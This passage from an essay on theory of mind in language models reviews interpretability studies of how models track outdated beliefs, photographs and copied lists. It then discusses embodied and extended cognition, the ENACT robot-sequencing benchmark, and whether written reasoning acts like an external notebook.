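| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Beliefs match Python code more closely than they match photographs, even though the belief and photograph stories are almost the same, so similar wording cannot explain the first column. Most heads hardly affect the answer, so the correlations depend mainly on the few dozen that do.

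In the stories, an outdated belief or photograph always corresponds to the first place mentioned, so the divergence heads might simply signal that the earlier place is the answer. The code helps to test this. In 144 short programs that varied the positions separately, the heads' outputs followed the difference between copies and shared lists much more closely than any position. Patching the heads still worked when the answer was at the same position in both programs. In a second set of programs, however, the outputs followed position more closely than divergence, and the researchers do not claim that the signal is free of positional information.

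### Moving the signal between tasks

The same heads could still carry a different signal in each task. Sahin and colleagues therefore took 22 divergence heads and calculated how each head's average output differs between outdated and up-to-date records. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs, scaled to the size that is natural for the task being edited. Directions from photographs shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits towards the other place, compared with 20.9 for directions from beliefs and 15.6 for directions from code. These figures are in addition to the effect of random edits of the same size. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction:

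| Source of the direction | Belief prompts | Photograph prompts | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A shift of 15.6 logits multiplies the odds of the other answer by about six million, so even a direction taken from Python lists can strongly edit beliefs. Transfer from beliefs to Python lists is much weaker. The tasks probably share part of the signal, but each also has its own part.

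The researchers also tested how the signal reaches the answer. They calculated the average difference in the model's activations between false-belief and true-belief stories, just before the last retrieval heads. When they subtracted four times this difference from the activations for false-belief stories, the retrieval heads attended more to the truck's present location than to its old one, but the model named the present location in only 5.3% of these stories. When they added the same amount to the activations for true-belief stories, the model named the old location in 31.1% of them. Redirecting attention is therefore only part of how the model produces an answer.

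Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mechanism and the lookback work together. The divergence signal would determine whether to fetch the stored or the current value, and a lookback would fetch it.

### Beliefs and other departures from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar division of labour. They used statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Edits that controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief were about 90% as effective on answers about reality, so the part of the network that holds the colour does not separate the two. The separation happens at the question, where one set of directions selects the believed colour and a largely independent set selects the real one. The researchers call these sets routers.

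A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compared sentences about beliefs with sentences about paintings, hypothetical situations and the past. A router trained on one kind of sentence also controlled the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random edit and 1 is full control, the transfer was 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three language models with about 3 billion weights each. Beliefs did not differ from the other kinds in this respect. However, the text stated every belief outright. In the first study, models of this size could not reliably work out a belief from what a character had seen, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs that a model has to infer.

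A possible counterexample comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI research system built on Claude Opus 4.7 designed and ran the experiments. The prompts attributed a mistaken belief to somebody, for example that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Disabling one attention head in Pythia, a model with 1 billion weights, reduced accuracy on what the person believes from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on the facts at 71%. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on beliefs rose to 100%. These heads separate beliefs from facts, but the experiment didn't compare beliefs with other false sources, such as a poster that gives the wrong city. The first head may therefore process any claim that the text attributes to a source.

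### Two senses of "domain-general"

Sahin and colleagues call a mechanism domain-general if the network uses it for several kinds of content, such as beliefs, photographs and lists. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues used their fruit and film stories to test for abstractness, which instead requires the same principles about belief and desire to apply in every setting. A system could have either property without the other. For example, a mechanism devoted to beliefs might handle every story about people but play no part in reading code, while a detector of outdated copies might work on any content but contain nothing about why people act.

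The shared heads are good evidence against the model relying on memorised stories. If it had only learned to complete the Sally and Anne story, we would not expect it to use the same heads for Python lists. A template could still explain the results, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge, but it would have to be abstract enough to cover all three tasks.

One reading of their results is that the network assembles a theory of mind from general parts. In a causal model of a mind, the world affects a person's beliefs through what the person sees. If Alice doesn't see the truck move, her belief doesn't change, just as a copy of list `a` doesn't change when `a` does. Any causal model of belief has to represent whether a change carries over, and a network need not learn to do this separately for people and for lists. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) makes a related point about children.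 Even if they have a special mechanism for reasoning about minds, that mechanism alone cannot get them through a false-belief task, because they also need language and working memory to follow the story. So a network's use of general parts is no argument against its having a theory of mind.

The other reading is that the network succeeds without any model of minds. It only chooses between an old value and a current one, which is enough to answer correctly in these stories. Alice always wants to find the truck, Sarah always wants her library book, and Jennifer always answers honestly about her friend's hair colour. Because the desires never vary, the right answer is always whatever the character believes. A photograph has no desires and does nothing, so a mechanism that treats Alice like a photograph captures at most how her belief gets its content, and leaves out how belief and desire together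 cause action.

Both readings predict the same shared heads, so the results don't show which is correct. Sahin and colleagues say they have not established whether the models also reason about minds. They tested only first-order beliefs (beliefs about the world, not about other beliefs), in three story templates with one change each. They did not test desires or intentions, or edit the heads during the more varied stories that ExploreToM generates. They steered only Qwen.

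### False beliefs and false photographs in the brain

Psychologists have used the same comparison to argue that people do have special machinery for thinking about minds. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives a typical pair of stories. In one, Julia sees an ice cream van drive towards the lake but does not see it turn towards the town hall. In the other, she photographs the van by a pond before it leaves for the market place. Belief stories produce more activity than photograph stories in several brain regions. In *Taking common ground into account*, these included the medial prefrontal cortex and, on both sides of the brain, the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Many researchers consider the right junction specialised for thinking about what others think.

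A brain scan that subtracts activity for photographs from activity for beliefs shows only differences, so any mechanism the two tasks share disappears from the result. Correlating the scores of all the heads mainly shows what the tasks have in common, and a few heads devoted to beliefs would hardly affect the correlation. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't establish that people have a mechanism for minds that Qwen lacks. Qwen could have heads devoted to beliefs, since 49 of its heads had a significant divergence score for beliefs and only 19 for photographs. In Gemma the numbers were 38 and 47, so there is no consistent surplus for beliefs across the two models.

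The brain studies also have critics. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011) argue in *False belief vs. false photographs* that stories about photographs are harder to keep in mind than stories about beliefs. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as the load on working memory rises, so they think the difference in activity between the two kinds of story may reflect effort rather than theory of mind. The psychologist Jason Mitchell points out that a similar region is active in tasks that require participants to redirect their attention but have nothing to do with other people.

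The psychologist Josef Perner objected that a "false" photograph isn't false. It correctly shows where the van was, whereas Julia is wrong about where the van is now. The objection also applies to the language model study, because a copied list isn't wrong about the original either. The divergence heads may therefore register that a record is separate from the current state of the world, without representing that anyone is mistaken.

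*Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) uses a comparison that avoids Perner's objection. In its films, a woman sees which of two boxes contains an object and leaves, and a man swaps the boxes. She returns and marks the wrong box, and the patient has to work out from her mistake where the object is. In the photograph version, the patient's clue to the object's present location is a picture taken before the swap, so the picture does misrepresent the situation.

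Of 11 patients with brain damage, four passed both the belief task and the photograph task, and seven failed both. Three of those who failed had damage to the left temporoparietal junction, yet they did well on control trials that made similar demands on memory and self-control. Apperly and colleagues found no evidence that beliefs and photographs depend on different processes. They note that the shared process might be general, or it might be a process for beliefs that people also use for photographs. The contrast between people and language models is therefore less clear than the brain scans suggest.

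### An experiment to separate the readings

Sahin and colleagues recommend stories with more places and more characters, because with only two places a network can find the answer by avoiding the truck's present location. Children may use a similar method. According to the editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities*, Pesch and colleagues gave 85 four- and five-year-olds false-belief tasks with three or four options. The children did worse than with two options, and those who failed were more likely to choose an irrelevant option than the one that matched reality. They may have reasoned only that the character had not seen the change and so would choose wrongly.

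Adding places would test whether a network represents what Alice believes, but not whether it combines her belief with what she wants. For that, her desire has to vary. Suppose Alice can walk home along Elm Avenue or Juniper Lane. In one version she wants tacos, and in the other she owes the truck's owner money and wants to avoid him. She has missed the truck's move from Elm to Juniper. The tester then edits the divergence heads so that they mark her belief as up to date. If the network predicts her action from her belief and desire together, its answers should change as follows:

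| | Alice wants tacos | Alice wants to avoid the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Elm | Juniper |
| After the edit | Juniper | Elm |

The same edit should move the two answers in opposite directions, but if the heads only switch the network from retrieving the old location to retrieving the current one, it should push both towards Juniper. The tester should also check related questions that depend on the same belief, such as whether Alice will be surprised to find Elm Avenue empty. Patching her desire from one version into the other should also reverse the prediction.

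If the two answers changed in opposite directions, that would support the first reading, in which a general detector of outdated records supplies one part of a model of minds. If both answers moved towards Juniper, even though the unedited model had answered every version correctly, the network would be working out its answers about avoidance in some other way. Before concluding this, the tester should repeat the edit at earlier layers and at the words that describe what Alice saw, because the network may combine belief with desire before it processes the question.

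## What embodied and extended cognition imply for the tests

Most experiments so far test for a causal model inside a network. Supporters of embodied and enactive accounts of the mind think that knowledge of causes comes from acting and noticing what happens, and some of them doubt that skilled behaviour needs an internal model at all. Supporters of extended cognition think part of a thinking system can lie outside the head, for example in a notebook, so a test confined to the network could miss that part.

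### Skill without an internal model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks 1991) explains that they had no central model of their surroundings. Each robot ran several activities in parallel, each of which linked sensing directly to action. One might steer away from anything close, for example, while another heads for open space. Brooks summed up the idea as "the world is its own best model". Such a robot doesn't need a map that shows the desk, because it can detect the desk whenever it comes near.

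Critics thought Brooks rejected internal representations altogether. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later passage in which Brooks called this criticism invalid. Brooks had opposed the detailed, objective models of traditional AI, but accepted that a robot could have "representations which are partial models of the world".

Such robots are not a counterexample to the theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and a robot that swerves around the nearest desk may be such an agent.

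Success while the scene is in view is therefore weak evidence for an internal model, because the system can keep checking the scene. A tester can remove this help by hiding a cup behind a screen and seeing whether the robot still reaches for the right place. False-belief stories also remove it, because nothing in the room shows that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and going by the marble's actual position gives the wrong answer.

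A language model can refer back to the story, which stays in the prompt. But the lookback mechanism works only because the network has already labelled the story's words with who did what, so the model still depends on an internal record.

### Perception as a skill

The word "enactive" comes from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) explains that the book describes cognition as something an organism brings about by interacting with its surroundings. Later writers developed this into a theory that perceiving is knowing how sensory input changes when the body moves. For example, if you move your eyes left, the things you see shift right. If you turn your head, a sound reaches each ear at a slightly different time and loudness, which helps you locate it.

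Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that turned pictures from a camera into touches on a blind person's skin. After some hours of practice, a user could recognise the shapes of a table and chairs, but the device worked only if the user controlled the camera's movements. This is good evidence that action matters for learning to perceive, but weaker evidence that it matters for learning about causes in general, since people learn much of what they know about causes from others.

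Rafiee and Sutton argue that most AI research, including work on language models, has neglected these ideas. They think reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, comes closest to them. Such an agent gathers its own data and learns which actions lead to reward later. But people still choose the reward, whereas for an organism success and failure depend on whether it keeps itself alive.

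They use an example from Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson, traffic lights, to illustrate the weakness of learning by observation. A system that has watched many lights can predict that yellow follows green, but what it has learned doesn't help if the light breaks or somebody needs to stop the traffic. In Pearl's terms, it has learned associations but cannot predict the results of interventions.

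The example is convincing for a system exposed only to working traffic lights. Language models are also trained on text about power cuts, crossing buttons and police officers who direct traffic. Testing would have to show whether they can handle a kind of breakdown that this text doesn't describe, and Rafiee and Sutton leave the design of such tests to future work.

In *Generating Meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument but still hold that organisms have internal models. They describe language models, which predict the next word, and brains, which predict the next sensation, as generative models. An organism's model also has to predict and control the effects of its own actions, so every action tests it. They consider this interaction with the world essential for genuine understanding. In work on the brain, Pezzulo and colleagues (2023) suggest that an organism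 may have several such models, some for immediate action and others for planning. If this account is right, probes and patching are still suitable methods, and the disagreement is about which systems have a model that these methods could find.

### What a body might be needed for

Arguments about embodiment often conflate three claims. Experiments can directly address only the claim that a system needs a body to learn a causal model. If a model trained on text reliably predicted the results of interventions it had never read about, this claim would be false. Failure would not prove the claim true, because too little data or a poor training method could also cause a model to fail.

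A more direct experiment would train two copies of a network in a simulated kitchen. One copy would choose its own actions, and the other would receive a recording of everything the first did and saw. Since both would get the same data, any difference in their test results would have to come from choosing the actions.

Others claim that without a body, a causal model would mean nothing to the system that contains it. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, the information in a computer means something only to its users. The paper proposes that an artificial agent could have a standard of its own if it acted to minimise "expected free energy", roughly by reducing its uncertainty and staying in the conditions it expects to be in. It also considers the objection that such a program might only model an agent to which things matter, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Two people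 could agree about every output and activation of the program and still disagree about this, because the answer, as with teleosemantic accounts, depends on a theory of meaning as well as on what the system does.

The strongest claim is that nothing without a body has cognition. Many enactivists define cognition partly by how an organism maintains itself. By that definition, a language model has no cognition however well it predicts, so no test score could count for or against the claim. A functional test can still show whether the model has a structure that predicts what happens after a change.

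It is also unclear what counts as a body. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a software agent with tools would qualify, and whether "self-maintenance" in a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. Oren Etzioni had already argued in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, that operating systems and databases are real environments in which software can act. A coding agent that deletes a file, sees a program fail and restores the file has acted and observed the result. If acting is what matters for learning about causes, such experience may be enough for some domains, though it wouldn't teach the agent how a wet glass slips.

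### Putting a robot's actions in order

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of embodied cognition in vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. It has 8,972 questions, each with 3 to 10 pictures from a robot's point of view. The pictures come from 29 household activities in a robot simulator and were taken at moments when something had changed, such as when the robot gripped a drill.

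Half the questions are about predicting states from actions. The model sees the first picture and a list of changes in the right order, and has to sort the remaining pictures, which are shuffled. In the other half, the pictures are in order and the model has to sort the changes, so it infers actions from states. A program accepts any order that fits the information given. These are the average shares of correct steps:

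| | Sorting pictures, 3 in total | Sorting pictures, 10 in total | Sorting changes, 3 pictures | Sorting changes, 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 46.9% | 86.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 37.0% | 87.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7% | 20.2% | 73.3% | 28.5% |
| People | 93.6% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

People did as well with ten pictures as with three, while the models did far worse. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

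Most models were better at inferring actions than at predicting states. Wang and colleagues write that this was consistent, but one small model, Idefics3, was worse at inferring actions at every length. The score also penalizes a misplaced picture more than a misplaced change, because the picture can spoil both the step before it and the step after it, while the change spoils only one step. Counting only perfect answers avoids this problem. On questions made with four pictures from real videos, InternVL3.5 put all the changes in order 85% of the time and all the pictures in order 50% of the time, so this model really is better at inferring actions.

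Wang and colleagues suggest that the models are better at reasoning in words about what has happened than at imagining what will happen. A simpler explanation is that shuffled pictures give the model more pairs to consider. With ten pictures already in order, it has only nine neighbouring pairs to compare, but if nine of them are shuffled, any of 81 ordered pairs could be neighbours.

The abstract of the conference version, *ENACT* (2026), says that correct answers indicate "a solid understanding of how the environment will evolve given one's actions". This claim is too strong, because the questions describe each action by its result. If a question states that the fridge becomes open, answering it does not require knowing that pulling the handle opens the fridge. ENACT therefore mostly tests whether a model can recognise and track the state of a scene. A harder version would describe only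 the robot's movements and require the model to predict their effects.

The gap between people and models is also weak evidence that a body is necessary, since people differ from these models in many other ways. A closer comparison sets Cosmos-Reason1, a small model trained on data about physical interaction, against three others of similar size. It got 24.9% of steps right when sorting ten pictures, compared with 17.0% to 18.3% for the others, but did worse than all of them with three pictures. GPT-5 did much better than Cosmos-Reason1 at both lengths, so such data may help with long sequences but matter less than a model's general ability. Cosmos-Reason1 also has no body of its own and learned from records of physical interaction.

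### Learning from other people's actions

The main reply to the embodied argument is that text records the results of other people's actions, as Lampinen and colleagues pointed out about reports of experiments. Pictures record such results too.

Some of the errors in ENACT suggest that the models learned from records of human bodies. When sorting pictures, GPT-5 mini mistook changes involving the robot's left hand for changes involving its right hand in 9.4% of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 4.7%. Raising the camera half a metre above eye level lowered the model's accuracy on this task by 13 percentage points, and very wide-angle lenses also lowered it. Changing the robot's colour made no significant difference. A model that had learned from photographs and videos taken from about eye level, showing mostly right-handed people, would make these mistakes.

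Second-hand experience has gaps, however. People rarely write down how hard they squeeze a tomato to see if it is ripe. A reader also can't choose which experiment comes next. This limit applies mainly during initial training, because a finished model can experiment if a tester lets it, as in the simulated rooms with altered physical laws.

When a model fails to discover such a law, the tester can use two copies of the model to check whether its choice of experiments was the problem. One copy chooses its own experiments, while the other reads the results of experiments chosen by an expert. If only the second copy finds the law, the model can draw the right conclusion from good evidence but is bad at choosing experiments. If neither finds it, the model has trouble drawing the conclusion from the results, and letting it run more experiments may not help.

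### Otto's notebook

Extended cognition begins from everyday cases in which people use objects to help them think. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe players of Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button, and about a second in the imagination. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so pressing the button is part of their thinking.

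In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

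The reasoning in "The Extended Mind" is now known as the parity principle, which holds that if something outside the head does a job we would call cognitive if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. "The Extended Mind" supports this with an imaginary double of Otto who has written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. The two men differ only in what their notebooks contain, and that difference changes what they do. This resembles the evidence from editing a network's activations, except that the change is made to a notebook.

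Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they don't count every useful object. They list four features that make the notebook a clear case: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically trusts that information, and he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

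Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that Clark and Chalmers face a dilemma over their last condition, which requires Otto to have consciously accepted the information in the past. Otto can always telephone directory enquiries, and he believes whatever number the operator gives him. Without the condition, he would count as already believing every number in the directory, which is absurd. The condition excludes those numbers, but it gives special importance to conscious acceptance, which happens inside the head. It then seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook as a tool. Rupert prefers this view, that thinking depends heavily on the environment but does not extend into it.

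Rupert also argues that notebooks and memories work too differently for a single scientific theory to cover both. People keep track of a conversation in memory without effort, but someone using a notebook would have to keep leafing through it, which would make normal conversation impossible. Clark and Chalmers consider such differences shallow, and argue that a woman with a slow connection to her own memory would still have beliefs. That is a good reply about whether Otto has a belief, but Rupert's point still matters for predicting how the two kinds of memory will perform.

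### Retrieval, tools and written reasoning

Many language models also have something like a notebook. In *retrieval*, a program searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a chatbot they built this way, Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. It combines GPT-3.5 with 58 of Clark's publications, split into 7,931 paragraphs. For each question, an app finds the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model.

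Smart and colleagues found two differences between Digital Andy and Otto. GPT-3.5 already knew some of what was in the documents, and it never decided to look anything up, because the app did that for it. They think the overlap in knowledge matters little as long as the model uses the retrieved text. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system because of the second difference, although they note that this is the lead author's view and that not all of them agree on its importance. The objection does not apply to models that decide when to search or use a calculator, as many now do.

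In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 did not recognise Clark's term "wideware" when given a standard prompt and no retrieval. It explained the term with retrieval, but also without retrieval when the prompt told it to impersonate Clark. Changing both the prompt and the retrieval at once would have made the knowledge seem to come from the documents, when it was already in the network. Similarly, an instruction to "think about causes" might help a model even if the notes it then writes do not.

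Written reasoning has more in common with Otto's notebook than Digital Andy's retrieval does, because the model writes the notes itself and can use them at every later step. The notes usually disappear when the conversation ends, though, so they are not a permanent memory. A web page that the model could find but has not read is more like the telephone directory in Rupert's example, and being able to find the page is not evidence that the model already knows what it contains.

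The notes also have to affect what their user does. As Smart and colleagues point out, if Inga looked up the address but ignored it and relied on her memory, the notebook would not be part of her belief. The same applies to a language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives the answer it would have given without it.

### A model that passes only with notes

Suppose Jason likes only apples and may cross the room to a basket. Before he moves, a language model gives a probability of 0.25 that he expects to find apples only in the basket, and 0.75 that he expects some in the box beside him. It predicts that he will cross with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Once he crosses, the consistent answer is

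P(expects apples only in basket | crosses) = (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.73

Asked for an answer at once, the model gives 0.4 and so fails the consistency test. When it can write first, it produces these notes, calculates 0.73 and passes:

```
belief ──> action <── desire

P(expects apples only in basket) = 0.25
P(crosses | expects apples only in basket) = 0.8
P(crosses | expects apples in box) = 0.1
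```

The failure shows that the network's immediate predictions and inferences do not fit together. The network may still have a causal model of minds but be unable to do the arithmetic without writing it down. To check, the tester can ask it a question about coloured balls in two bags, using the same numbers and again requiring an immediate answer. If the network gets that right, its difficulty is more likely to be with beliefs than with arithmetic.

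The notes are also evidence about the network. Unless the prompt supplied the diagram, the network had to choose the variables and the direction of the arrows. If it can do this for many unfamiliar situations, it has something like a theory in the sense of Chandra and colleagues. The story in which Zoe looks for Jason would be a good test, because the correct diagram must include her beliefs about his beliefs.

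A tester can check whether the network and its notes together use the causal model by editing the notes. If the tester changes 0.25 to 0.5 and lets the model continue, the answer should rise to 0.89. If the tester instead sets both probabilities of crossing to 0.1, belief no longer affects action, and the answer should fall to 0.25. If the answer stays at 0.73 in both cases, it did not come from the notes. The model might also correct the edit, so the tester should read what it writes next.

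A model could instead write the diagram as a program and have a separate interpreter run it. The network then supplies the causal model and the interpreter does the calculation. The system of Gelpí and colleagues divides the work in a similar way, but the researchers built in that division, so the consistency of its inferences is partly their achievement. For this reason, a tester should report separately what each arrangement can do:

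| What the tester provides or allows | What a pass is evidence for |
|---|---|
| An immediate answer only | The network's own predictions and inferences are consistent |
| Free written reasoning | The network can choose a suitable method and carry it out with notes |
| An instruction to draw a causal diagram | The network can build a causal model when told to |
| A finished diagram | The network can calculate with a causal model that somebody else built |
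| An interpreter for programs | The network can write a causal model for another program to run |

A useful report might give a model's consistency under three conditions, such as 40% of questions when it answered at once, 90% when it wrote notes, and 45% when the tester replaced its notes with those for a different story. These invented figures would show that the contents of the notes matter, not just the extra text. The report should also include the exact prompts and identify who decided to use each tool.

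Clark and Chalmers could accept all these results and say that the network and its notes form one cognitive system, while Rupert could accept them and say that the network uses its notes as a tool. How the model will run matters more to somebody choosing one. If an application switches off written reasoning to save time, the score with notes is weak evidence of how the model will perform there.

### People with paper

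Many people use paper to multiply 777 by 999. If they get 776,223, we say they can multiply, even if they couldn't have done it in their heads. Giving a language model credit only for immediate answers would hold it to a stricter standard. A comparison can also be unfair to people, as in the study of nested beliefs by You and colleagues, where models could reason in writing but the human participants could not even reread the stories.

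A fairer study would compare a language model's immediate answers with those people give without paper, and its written reasoning with those people give with paper. The first comparison would still be imperfect, because a person without paper can think silently for a minute, while a network that writes nothing must reach its answer in a fixed number of layers. Giving people only a few seconds would reduce the difference. If most people failed the consistency test about Jason under that limit but passed it with paper and more time, the same pattern in a language model would not be a good reason to deny that it has a causal model of minds.
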